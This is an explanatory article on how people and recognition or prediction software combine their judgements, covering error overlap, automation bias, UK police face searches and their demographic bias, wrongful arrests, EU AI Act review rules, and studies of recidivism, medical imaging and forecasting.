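The paper also cites evidence that people miss impostors more often when impostors are rare. In research by Papesh and Goldinger, people missed nearly half of the different-person pairs when these made up 10% of the test, and a quarter when they made up half. Almost all travellers use their own passports, so an officer may catch a much smaller share of false positives than a balanced laboratory test suggests.

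People who thought well of the software gained more from it. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* re-analysed data from 101 people in Carragher and Hancock's first two experiments. Those who would choose a computer's help again improved by 12.9 points, and those who would prefer a human partner improved by 5.6. The 72 who thought the computer probably outperformed them improved by 10.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the 29 who thought the opposite. The researchers asked these questions after the task, so a good experience with the aid could have caused the favourable opinion.

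*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* then describes a new experiment with 160 people and an aid that was right 95% of the time. People with more trust in automation, relative to their confidence in themselves, again gained more. On average, both those who trusted the aid and those who didn't scored below 95%. A few people scored 100%, so they corrected all of the aid's errors and overrode none of its right answers. A second test would be needed to tell how much of that was skill.

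Maximising reviewers' trust in the software is a poor goal for an institution, because a reviewer who trusts it completely only matches its accuracy and repeats all its errors. Bartlett and colleagues later re-analysed Carragher and Hancock's data and found that people's use of the aid fitted some of the least efficient models of joint decision-making. The inefficiency comes from poor choices about which of the software's answers to overrule, and more trust leads people to overrule fewer answers without helping them choose which ones.

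### Advice from machines that err like people

In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) studied how overlap in errors affects people's willingness to take advice, using 901 participants. First, 305 people judged 50 cases in one of three tasks: whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again. The researchers then built artificial aids by changing some of the correct answers. One kind erred on the cases people most often got wrong, another on the cases people most often got right, and a third at random. The researchers gave all three kinds the same accuracy, either that of the human majority (60% to 76%, depending on the task) or 84%.

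The other 596 people each judged 50 cases, answering before and after they saw the advice. They learned the right answers during the first 25 cases and earned money for accuracy on the last 25. The table gives the results over all tasks, with the last two columns calculated from the researchers' regression.

| Aid's errors | Person first disagreed | Accepted contrary advice | Accepted it when right | Accepted it when wrong |
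|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like people's | 26% | 43% | 47% | 34% |
| Random | 44% | 31% | 37% | 21% |
| Unlike people's | 57% | 26% | 36% | 12% |

People were more willing to accept advice that contradicted their own answer when it came from the aid that made errors like theirs. They also rated that aid as more useful, more predictable and about 6 points more accurate than the aid that erred where most people were right, although the two were equally accurate. An institution that lets its officers choose between two programs may therefore end up with the one whose errors they share.

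The aid that erred unlike people contradicted them more than twice as often as the aid that erred like them, so it changed more of their decisions overall. It also raised their accuracy slightly more, according to Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, but it fell further short of what it could have contributed. People rejected 64% of its correct answers that contradicted their own. They were good at rejecting its wrong ones, presumably because most people found those cases easy. The gap between r and w was 24 points for this aid and 13 for the other, so people were better at choosing when to accept an aid's answer if its errors overlapped less with their own.

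Participants almost never changed their answer once the aid agreed with them; only about 1% of all decisions moved from agreement to disagreement. Having people answer before they see the aid's answer therefore leaves nearly all shared errors uncorrected, and there are more shared errors when the aid tends to make the same mistakes as people.

These aids were deliberately extreme, and real programs fall somewhere between them. None of the three tasks involved judging whether two faces matched, and people may be more or less willing to take advice when they feel competent, as many do with faces.

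### When people count the same evidence twice

Another mistake, which economists call correlation neglect, is to treat two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same information. Someone who thinks two faces match may feel doubly sure after seeing that the software agrees, even if both relied on the same distinctive nose. Amin and colleagues built their February 2026 model around this mistake.

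It extends the cue model described earlier, with the person and the program each estimating an unknown quantity. Precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error, rises in proportion to the number of cues. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the program's cues that the person already has. The person knows how precise each estimate is and weights it accordingly, but treats the two as independent. If τ₀ is the precision of what anyone knows beforehand, τ_H the person's precision and τ_A the program's, the person's average squared error after taking the advice is

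1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error if the two estimates were independent. The second is the extra error caused by overlap, which combines the loss of new information with the double counting.

Suppose the program is the judge with 16 cues in the earlier example and the person is the one with 9, and let τ₀ equal the person's precision, which is set to 1. The person's error alone is then 0.50 and the program's is 0.36. If they share 3 cues, λ is 19% and the advised person's error falls to 0.31, which is better than either alone and almost as good as the best possible use of the two estimates. If the program has all 9 of the person's cues, λ is 56% and the advised person's error is 0.40, which is better than the person alone but worse than the program. The person then has no information to add, and counting the same 9 cues twice makes the program's estimate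 worse.

Amin and colleagues derive the range of program precision in which an advised person does better than both the program and the unaided person. The table applies their formulas with the same assumptions, so a precision of 2 means the program is twice as precise as the person.

| Share of the program's cues that the person already has | Program precision at which advice is the best option |
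|---|---|
| 10% | up to 5.7 |
| 25% | up to 2.6 |
| 50% | up to 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| 70% | 0.8 to 1.06 |
| 75% or more | none |

Greater overlap narrows the range from both ends. Above the range, the program does better alone, because the person's double counting adds more error than their remaining new information removes. Below it, which is possible only if λ exceeds one half, the person does better without seeing the advice. When overlap is 75% or more, an institution with these values should use whichever of the two is more precise rather than combine them this way.

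In the model, if each new version of the software draws more cues at random from the same pool, its precision rises while λ stays about the same, so it eventually becomes too precise for the range. This happens only because of the person's mistake, since someone who combined the two estimates perfectly would never make the program's answer worse. Amin and colleagues recommend training people to allow for shared evidence, designing displays that separate new information from what the person already knows, and training software to predict what people miss. One problem with the last recommendation is that people have been found to follow less of a machine's contrary advice when its errors are unlike their own.

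Correlation neglect cannot explain most of what happened in the face experiments. A person who only ignored the overlap would give a highly accurate aid nearly all the weight and would hardly ever overrule it. Carragher and Hancock's volunteers overruled it often, so they must have underrated the aid, overrated themselves, or both. The model also concerns estimates of a quantity, not yes-or-no answers, so its thresholds don't carry over directly to face comparison. Amin and colleagues don't measure λ in any real setting either. An officer who sees only the two photographs the software compared probably has a higher overlap with it than one who also questions the traveller.

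### What each workflow costs and how to tell that it is failing

| Workflow | Main cost | What the records allow | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then see the software | Two judgements on each case | Measuring c, b, r and w | Final answers less accurate than the software's |
| See the software first | No independent answer | Counting overrides only | Known errors pass, or most overrides are wrong |
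| Never see it, and fuse the scores | No chance to stop an absurd answer | Measuring c and b | Fused scores less accurate than the software's |

Showing reviewers the software's answer first takes the least effort, but it makes it hard to tell whether they catch the software's errors. A reviewer who accepts everything looks the same in the records as one who checks carefully and finds nothing wrong. If the software is wrong on 0.2% of cases, 1,000 reviews contain about two errors, which is too few to estimate a catch rate, so the institution has to insert pairs with known answers. With 100 inserted errors and a catch rate of 80%, the estimate is accurate to within about 8 percentage points. The inserted pairs must also be rare, because people catch more impostors when they see more of them, and a test full of impostors would overstate the reviewers' usual catch rate.

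Some institutions reveal the software's answer without intending to. Automated passport gates send travellers to an officer when the software finds no match, so the officer knows what the software decided even without being shown its answer. European guidelines, as Carragher and Hancock report them, allow gates to reject up to 5% of genuine travellers. If one traveller in 10,000 were an impostor, a gate at that limit would send officers about 500 genuine travellers for each impostor. Howard and colleagues warn that officers may get into the habit of explaining away the software's rejections. A rise in the share of rejections that officers override is a warning sign only if some of the rejected travellers were impostors, so here too the institution needs test cases. To hide the software's answer, it would have to send officers some travellers whom the gate had accepted as well.

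A person who answers before seeing the software's answer has to make a second judgement afterwards, which can be quick. In the London experiments, participants gave 324 ratings in about 22 minutes, or roughly four seconds each, though they were untrained and often wrong. The greater drawback is that the person must judge the photographs fully before getting any help from the software, which limits the workflow to cases that deserve the time. The benefit is that the institution can see every change of mind. Once the truth is known, it can count how many wrong answers the advice corrected and how many right answers it spoiled. If r is no higher than w, the reviewers can't tell good advice from bad, and the institution should stop showing them the software's answer.

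None of these experiments randomly assigned people to answer before or after seeing the software's answer on the same test, so we don't know which order produces better final decisions. Answering first does have an advantage however the person uses the advice, because the institution keeps an independent answer. It can combine that answer with the software's score, or send disagreements to someone else. Howard and colleagues suggest that in forensic work, an examiner decide without seeing the software's result and a third party combine the two.

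Fusion avoids both automation bias and wrongful overriding. But Carragher and Hancock point out that the reviewer would still need some way to report an egregious error. If reviewers can report errors only after recording a rating, the report doesn't affect the rating. The institution should track how often those reports are right, because reviewers can end up using a channel meant for obvious mistakes to override results they merely disagree with.

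## Reviewing matches from large database searches

At a passport gate, the officer compares the traveller with the photograph the traveller has brought, but in a database search the software chooses the photographs and passes on only the most similar faces. The reviewer therefore sees the hardest non-matches the software could find and none of the millions of easy ones. This selection moves the reviewer's and the software's errors towards total overlap, even if the reviewer never defers to the software's answer.

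### How a search selects look-alikes

Suppose police search 19 million stored faces for a man who is not among them, using software that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10 million. On average, the search will return about two false candidates (19 million divided by 10 million), and the chance that it returns none is only 15%. The software correctly rejects nearly all the strangers, but the reviewer sees only the ones it wrongly matched. At a passport gate, the same program would let through one impostor in 10 million.

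Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers mistook pairs of strangers for the same person more often when the strangers were more alike. The table uses the bell-curve model to extend their two error rates in both directions. Each rate is labelled with the false match setting at which a program would match the pairs.

| Pairs of strangers | Share that a volunteer accepts as one person |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.15% (model) |
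| Match at one in 1,000 but not at one in 10,000 | 8.5% (measured) |
| Match at one in 100,000 | 21% (measured) |
| Match at one in 10 million | 36% (model) |

A reviewer who almost never confuses two random strangers would accept more than a third of the look-alikes from this search. If the search returned two look-alikes, the reviewer would accept at least one 59% of the time. The 36% is a rough estimate, because the last row extrapolates well beyond the data and each measured figure comes from only a few pairs of faces. It is more certain that reviewers accept look-alikes more often than random strangers.

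Laboratory studies seldom test people on strangers as similar as those a large database search returns. In the face study, the panels misjudged only 6 of the 126 different-person pairs that a program got wrong, but those pairs came from photographs of 600 people. The closest look-alike among 600 people is usually much less similar than the closest among 19 million.

A search also removes the differences in gender expression and ethnic appearance that helped those panels. Most candidates share the wanted person's gender and ethnic group, so the reviewer has to rely on finer details.

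Adding more faces to the database makes this worse. At a fixed threshold, a database ten times as large produces ten times as many false candidates. The operator can raise the threshold to keep the number down, but the false candidates that remain will be even closer look-alikes.

### People working through candidate lists

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists that a commercial program had drawn from more than a million Australian passport photographs. Each trial showed an applicant above eight candidates. In half of the trials, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked candidate with another photograph of the applicant, taken on average six to ten years earlier. Participants either picked the face they thought matched or answered that none did.

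In the first experiment, 36 students were right on 45% of the lists for adult applicants, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. Participants in the second experiment, who included staff of the Australian Passport Office, had up to 18 seconds per list.

| Group | Number of people | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
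| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50%, more than the students or the review staff, but would never have found a fraudulent applicant. The review staff used the same software at work and checked about 60 lists a day, but did no better than people with no experience. Length of employment was also unrelated to accuracy in both groups of staff. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

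The examiners were less likely than the other participants to pick a wrong face. But when the applicant was in the list, they answered "not there" about as often as everyone else. Their advantage was therefore mainly in avoiding errors that lead to an innocent person, although seven examiners are too few to estimate its size precisely.

White and colleagues argue that the lists were hard because software selected the faces. In earlier research with ten-face line-ups, people erred on about 30% of trials. The long gap between photographs explains why people in the new test failed to recognise the right face, but not why they also picked strangers more often from lists that didn't contain the applicant. They probably did so because a program searching a million photographs finds closer look-alikes than a researcher choosing from a small collection.

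White and colleagues also estimate that human error cuts the accuracy of the whole system to about half of what software tests report. This estimate is rough because software tests measure how often the right face appears in the list. The matching human figure is how often people pick that face when it is present, but the 48% also includes lists without it. Performance at work could be even worse, because people tend to miss rare targets, and White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent.

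Longer lists give the reviewer more chances to err. Someone who wrongly accepts one look-alike in twelve will pick a stranger from about half of all eight-face lists that lack the right person. If the faces further down were equally similar, the same reviewer would pick a stranger from 99% of such lists with 50 faces. The faces in real lists become less similar towards the end, so the true figure is lower. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition*, found that long lists made reviewers less accurate.

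Long lists bring little benefit when the photographs are good. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the program that UK police use for national searches, a newer version of the one in the passport study. The laboratory, which is the UK's national measurement institute, assumed lists of up to 200 faces. When the wanted person was in the database, the program ranked the right face first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches and second in two more, so with images like these, nearly everyone from third place down is the wrong person. Police images are often worse, and the right face may then rank lower, so an institution should set its list length by the quality of the image.

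### Group differences in the UK police search

UK police search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. The images they want to identify come from sources such as security cameras, phones and doorbells.

The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's test. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers (actors, film extras and police cadets) and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. The database had 30,000 photographs for each combination of sex and three ethnic groups. In 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so every candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

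| Threshold | Right person missed, if in the database | Searches returning a stranger, if not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |

A rate of 2.7% per search of 180,000 photographs is roughly one false match in 6.6 million comparisons, close to the one in 10 million assumed in the earlier example. The rates in the right-hand column would be much higher in a database 100 times larger.

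At a threshold of 0.8, searches returned a stranger for 5.5% of Black volunteers' images, 4.0% of Asian volunteers' and 0.04% of white volunteers'. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

A false match harms the look-alike whose photograph the search returns, not the person in the image, who isn't in the database. The look-alike is usually from the same group as the person in the image, so the number of innocent people from each group who face suspicion depends on whom the police are looking for as well as on the software. The laboratory estimated this number by weighting its searches to match police arrest numbers, using a threshold of 0.7 and counting only the top false candidate.

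| Group | Searches returning a stranger, threshold 0.8 | Share of arrests | Share of top false candidates, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 5.3% | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 1% | 4% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1% | 9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 0.1% | 13% | 14% |

Black women have the highest rate per search, but Asian men make up a far larger share of the false candidates because police search for men much more often. This calculation assumes that the groups are the same size, as in the test database, but the national database probably contains many more white men. Another estimate assumes that the national database's 19 million images are divided among the groups in the same proportions as arrests, and that all false candidates come from the wanted person's own group. At a threshold of 0.8, a search for an Asian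 man who isn't in the database would then return about 2.5 strangers on average, compared with 0.7 for a Black woman and 0.1 for a white woman. The figure for Asian men could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 4.6, because the test included only 45 Asian men.

The Home Office has bought a replacement program, which it says police can use at settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". That assurance is weaker than it may appear, because the existing program also has no statistically significant variation in false positives at a threshold of 0.85. Its false positive rate at that setting was still 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for white people. A test with a few hundred volunteers can't reliably detect a difference of that size, but over hundreds of thousands of searches a year in a much larger database, the same difference can produce many false candidates.

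### What happened when police raised the threshold

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, raised the threshold in 2024 after an earlier warning from the laboratory about bias. It lowered the threshold again within weeks, when forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, from the council's documents, that the share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Home Office and the council wouldn't tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use.

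According to the Home Office's summary, the program returned the right person in over 99% of searches at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, that is true only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, which suggests that the police setting was in this range, where the group differences were largest.

In the test, the program lost only about 8% of its true matches with a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.7, so the fall from 56% to 14% is much bigger than we would expect if most of those potential matches had been correct. Either many of the lost matches were false, or police images are so much poorer than the volunteers' photographs that true matches often score low. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* says that the higher threshold reduced both false positives and successful matches. The forces' records don't show how many of each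 they lost, and we can't tell from the number of potential matches whether the change made the searches worse.

### The human check in practice

The Home Office defends the system mainly by pointing to human review. A trained operator checks the candidates and passes any match they confirm to an investigating officer, who reviews it again and considers the other evidence. The laboratory tested only the software and left the operators' corrections out of scope, so its results show how many look-alikes reach the operators but not what share the operators reject (their coverage).

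The police inspectorate, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), examined how the review works in a report published in November 2026. According to HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a potential match through further enquiries. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the report as finding a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action".

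Training may be part of the reason. Biometric Update cites a Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database in which nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. It also reports that about a third of officers wrongly believed that a match meets the legal standard for identification evidence, or were unsure. Only 13% of eligible users answered the survey, so the figures may not represent the rest.

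Forces also keep too few records to find out how often the review fails. They must audit 1% of their search records. LBC reports that only two forces audited the right number and ten audited more, while 22 sent in no return or an incomplete one. Seven had not appointed an auditor, and in two the auditor couldn't open the database. The inspectors could not establish whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest, but because the system rarely collects such evidence, its absence is no reason to think there were no such arrests.

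### How a false candidate becomes an arrest

By June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union had counted at least 15 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false face matches. The count includes only cases that came to light, and nobody can calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many searches police made. In Britain, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025, according to the police chiefs' documents.

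Two months later, Hampshire police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old British Asian software engineer, at his home in Southampton. He was suspected of a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away (Wilding, 2026, *The rise of facial recognition policing*). *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) describes what happened next, but it is one side's account, as Gould is Choudhury's solicitor and is bringing a claim against the police.

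The case began when face recognition software matched a security camera image of the burglar with Choudhury's photograph in the national database. Officers then compared the same two images and repeated the software's error. Gould believes they noticed only that both men looked Asian and missed clear differences between them.

Thames Valley Police, which was investigating the burglary, could also have considered evidence other than the face. Choudhury lived far from the scene and had no convictions, and his photograph was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. According to Gould, the force disregarded this and asked Hampshire police to arrest him. The Hampshire officers relied on Thames Valley's conclusion, and nothing in the account suggests that they compared the faces again.

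The officers who came to interview Choudhury caught the mistake when they saw him in person and quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture. By then, he had spent almost ten hours in custody. The officers were also comparing faces, but they could see his current appearance, whereas the software had only a stored photograph that was more than four years old.

Asian men and people in their twenties were among the groups with the highest false positive rates in the laboratory's test. That makes a false match more likely for someone like Choudhury, but it doesn't prove that bias caused this one.

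Gould's account doesn't mention a witness line-up, but Detroit police held one before arresting Robert Williams, the first documented American case of a wrongful arrest after a face recognition match. A search had returned his driving licence photograph as a possible match for a shoplifter on a store's security video. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor for the store. She picked Williams, but she hadn't seen the theft and had only watched the same video.

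The contractor compared the suspect's photograph with the same footage the software had used, so the choice only appeared to be confirmation from a second source. Even a witness who had been in the store would have been a weak check. The software picks a suspect because he resembles the person in the video, and an uncertain witness will tend to choose whoever looks most like that person. The resemblance that brings up an innocent man in the search therefore also makes him stand out from the other five faces.

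Suppose, for illustration, that a candidate has a 10% chance of being the culprit, and that a witness picks the culprit from a line-up 80% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, being picked raises the candidate's chance of guilt from 10% to 47%. If the witness would pick an innocent look-alike found by the software 60% of the time, it raises that chance to only 13%. A detective who treats the second case like the first will greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

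### Testing the safeguards against overlap

A safeguard helps if it can be right when the search is wrong. Suppose police run 100 searches that return an average of 1.9 strangers each. The wanted person is in the database in half of the searches, and always appears in the list when they are. The table follows these candidates through several checks. Each reviewer accepts 67% of the right faces, as Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers did, and 36% of the look-alikes, as the model predicts. The other check, whether the suspect could have been at the scene, is assumed to clear 95% of innocent candidates and 10% of guilty ones.

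| Stage | Right people left | Wrong people left | Share who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates returned | 50 | 190 | 21% |
| After one reviewer | 34 | 68 | 33% |
| After a second reviewer who errs independently | 22 | 24 | 48% |
| After a second reviewer who makes the same errors | 34 | 68 | 33% |
| After one reviewer and a check of whether the suspect could have been there | 30 | 3 | 90% |

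Checking location works so well in this example because the search selected people only by their faces. The false candidates are scattered across the country, and most will live far from the crime or have been somewhere else at the time. Phone records, fingerprints and stolen goods can also distinguish the culprit from the false candidates. Any of these would have been an independent test in Choudhury's case.

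Some evidence appears independent but isn't. Everyone in a custody database has been arrested, so a previous arrest does little to distinguish the culprit from a look-alike. Living nearby is weaker evidence if the force searches a local database, as several UK forces do, because most of the false candidates will live nearby too. Clothing that matches the search image doesn't help if investigators find it in the suspect's photographs only after deciding that he is the culprit. Detectives should therefore decide what they expect to find before they look.

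A higher threshold leaves the closest look-alikes in the list, so a force that raises its threshold still needs evidence from outside the photographs.

Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, an organisation using a remote biometric identification system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification includes searching a database for an unknown person without their involvement, but not confirming a traveller's claimed identity. The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, so police searches, which can lead to an arrest, may be exempt.

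The EU has also postponed the rule's start date for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did so through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026. The Act doesn't bind police in the UK.

The two reviews need to be separate, because a second person who knows that a colleague has confirmed a match may simply agree. The reviews that the Home Office describes aren't separate, since the investigating officer sees only candidates that the operator has already confirmed. Separate reviewers can still make the same errors because of the photographs. In the table, adding a second reviewer raises the share of right people from 33% to 48% at best and has no effect at worst. Even in the best case, the second reviewer rejects a third of the right people whom the first accepted.

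The requirement for competence may do as much good as the requirement for two people. Adding another reviewer will not help much if the reviewers resemble the passport review staff in the Australian test, whereas two examiners would accept fewer wrong faces. Article 26(10) comes closer to requiring other evidence. For searches after the event, it forbids police to base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. But an authority could argue that a decision is not based "solely" on the output if an officer has glanced at the two photographs. Under that reading, a suspect in a case like Choudhury's would have no protection beyond the check that had already failed.

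Police could measure how well their reviewers reject look-alikes. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into candidate lists at work, which would show how often reviewers miss the right person. Measuring false matches would require searches for people known not to be in the database, like the laboratory's volunteers. Reviewers would receive the resulting lists among their normal cases, without being told which were tests. Every candidate they confirmed would be an error, and a few hundred lists would give the Home Office an estimate of the coverage its main safeguard depends on.

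## Where other high-stakes decisions fall

Checking where a suspect was at the time of a crime works as a safeguard because the software picked him by his face alone. The same reasoning applies to decisions that don't involve faces. Before measuring anything, an institution can estimate how much a person's errors will overlap with a program's by asking what information each has about a case, and how much of what determines the outcome is missing from both.

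### Information that only one judge has

Overlap is likely to be low when the person has relevant information that the program lacks. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, give examples from field research. A program that scores calls to a child abuse hotline has administrative data about the family, but only the call worker hears the caller. Teachers compare what software reports about a student with how the student describes the problem and the student's body language. Software can follow long streams of data from bedside monitors, while a physician is better at noticing a change in the patient's emotional state.

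People often don't know which of their information a program lacks. Hotline workers told interviewers they were unsure what the program had access to. Holstein and colleagues tested whether reminders help by having 664 people predict house prices with a program's estimate available. Participants could see some features of the houses that the program lacked. Each person judged 12 houses for practice, learning the real price after each, and then 12 more without feedback. Reminders about the missing features made people more likely to combine the program's estimate with their own judgement, but didn't make their predictions more accurate. In every group, people using the program did better than the program alone. For people with little experience of browsing homes for sale, being made aware of the missing features during practice reduced accuracy, unless reminders naming the specific features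 continued afterwards.

A person and a program are likely to make many of the same errors when both work from the same short record, because they have few cues to weigh differently. Overlap is also high when the record leaves out the facts that determine the outcome. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. The best guess for each one is that he won't, so a person and a program that both make this guess share all 30 errors. A better program working from the same record would make the same errors.

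### Five decisions on one scale

Coverage allows a rough comparison between decisions. It equals the person's overall accuracy if the person's and the machine's errors are independent, and falls further below that accuracy the more the errors overlap.

| Decision | Person's accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Reading spinal X-rays | 79% | 77% |
| Comparing two faces (panel of three) | 83% to 98% | 71% to 79% |
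| Classifying colorectal lesions | 77% | 52% |
| Predicting reoffending (average of 20 people) | 65% | 46% |
| Judging the behaviour of AI systems (committee of three) | 62.5% | 37% |

The two medical rows use the accuracies and ceilings calculated earlier from Campagner and colleagues' counts. They represent the only two of the seven studies with a real program. Because those figures are rounded, the coverage could be off by about four points. The last row uses the answers Shi and colleagues collected. The range for faces is wide because the panels saw few of the easy pairs.

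The radiologists and the program looked at the same X-rays, yet their errors were almost independent. An image contains far more cues than a short written record, so two judges can rely on different parts of the same image. Seeing the same material is therefore a weaker sign of overlapping errors for images than for short records. However, the study had only 12 images, and the colorectal study shows much more overlap.

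### Reoffending

The reoffending row comes from *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018). They studied 1,000 American defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial risk program, had scored. In an earlier study, Dressel and Farid had asked online workers to predict whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Tan and colleagues averaged 20 workers' predictions for each defendant and compared the averages with COMPAS's predictions.

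COMPAS and the workers were both right on 49.0% of the defendants, only COMPAS was right on 16.2%, only the workers on 15.9%, and neither on 18.9%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 12%. Choosing the correct prediction every time they disagreed would give 81% accuracy, which looks like ample room for improvement, since each is right about 65% of the time.

Tan and colleagues found almost no way to use that room for improvement. The workers saw seven facts about each defendant, such as age, charge and number of previous offences, plus race in one version of the test. Number of previous offences and age most influenced the predictions of both the workers and COMPAS. Both were right about defendants at the extremes, where one group averaged 7.9 previous offences and the other 0.34. The defendants whom both got wrong looked just like others with the opposite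 outcome.

The researchers then trained models on the 32% of defendants over whom the two judges disagreed. The best model had an AUC of 0.60 ± 0.07, which fell only to 0.59 without COMPAS. It classified about 56% of these defendants correctly, averaging the rates for those who reoffended and those who didn't, while always following COMPAS would have been right on about half. The model would therefore raise overall accuracy by just under two points, compared with a ceiling of 16, and a gain of zero is within the margin of error.

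Several features of the data may exaggerate the overlap. The record shows only new arrests or convictions, so if a defendant reoffended without being caught, two correct predictions of reoffending would count as a shared error. The workers were also not judges, and a judge in court learns much more than seven facts. Tan and colleagues warn that this extra information can also hurt, citing research in which judges and physicians made worse decisions because of how they responded to it.

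Measuring overlap for real judges is harder because a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if the judge releases him, so wrongful detentions never appear in the records as errors. Later work has looked mostly at how people use such tools. Holstein and colleagues cite criminal justice studies in which people's choices about when to follow a program widened the differences between demographic groups. They also cite child welfare studies in which human discretion narrowed these differences compared with the program alone. Part of the reason may be that hotline workers could draw on the call itself, but those studies do not test this explanation.

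### Medical imaging and diagnosis

In the five studies by Campagner and colleagues that used simulated machine answers, coverage ranged from about 33% for heart ECGs to 75% for knee scans. These figures depend partly on where the researchers placed the machine's errors. Coverage for the two real systems was 77% and 52%, which suggests that in some imaging tasks clinicians correctly judge at least half of the cases a program gets wrong.

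Recent studies show that clinicians can easily fail to use that potential. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026) summarises a keynote by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose Harvard laboratory ran a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The program had a higher AUC than 78% of the radiologists, but its help did not make them more accurate on average. Rajpurkar's team attributes this to "automation neglect", the tendency to give a program's answer too little weight, the reverse of automation bias. Clinicians gained most when they were unsure and the program was confident, and did worse when the program was unsure.

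Rajpurkar proposes that software read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the software's answer only when they are unsure. This would avoid the harmful advice, but nobody would check the software's confident errors, as with any rule based on the machine's confidence. He also points out that an average gain of zero can hide large gains for some radiologists and losses for others.

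A gain in speed or sensitivity may justify the software even if a person and a program together never do better than the better of the two alone. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites a chest X-ray study in which radiologists working from AI drafts wrote reports faster and caught more abnormalities, without a loss in overall quality. The review concludes from such studies that a clinician and a program together can do better than either alone. Comparing radiologists with and without drafts can't establish that, because it doesn't test the program alone.

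Trials of diagnosis from case descriptions have the same gap. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomised trial, a language model raised clinicians' scores by 9.9 points over conventional resources when it gave the first opinion and by 6.8 points when it gave the second. The difference between the two orders could have been due to chance.

When researchers do test the AI alone, it is doubtful that the human-AI pair performs better. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), assisted physicians' odds of success were 1.24 times those of the standalone system, but the confidence interval runs from 0.45 to 3.44, so the study is too small to tell a large gain from a large loss. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled similar studies and found that clinicians with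 a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

### Forecasting

A forecaster gives a probability or a quantity, so errors have a size and a direction. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be certain of benefiting from a program whose quality they don't know. Forecasters are often in this situation because a model's predictions are easy to collect, but the outcomes may not be known for months.

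If the person knew exactly how the program's forecasts related to the truth, any new information in them would help. Without that knowledge, Byun and Wilder show that a gain is guaranteed if the program's forecasts follow the truth to at least some minimum degree and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If the errors do tend to go in the same direction, a guarantee requires that

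shared error < (minimum link between the program's forecasts and the truth) × (share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise)

The shared error and the link are both covariances, which measure how strongly two quantities move together. The shared error is calculated with the truth held fixed. For a program to help, a forecaster whose predictions are 20% noise can have only a quarter as much shared error with it as a forecaster whose predictions are 80% noise. Almost any decent program can therefore improve a poor forecaster's predictions, but a good forecaster needs one with unusually different errors.

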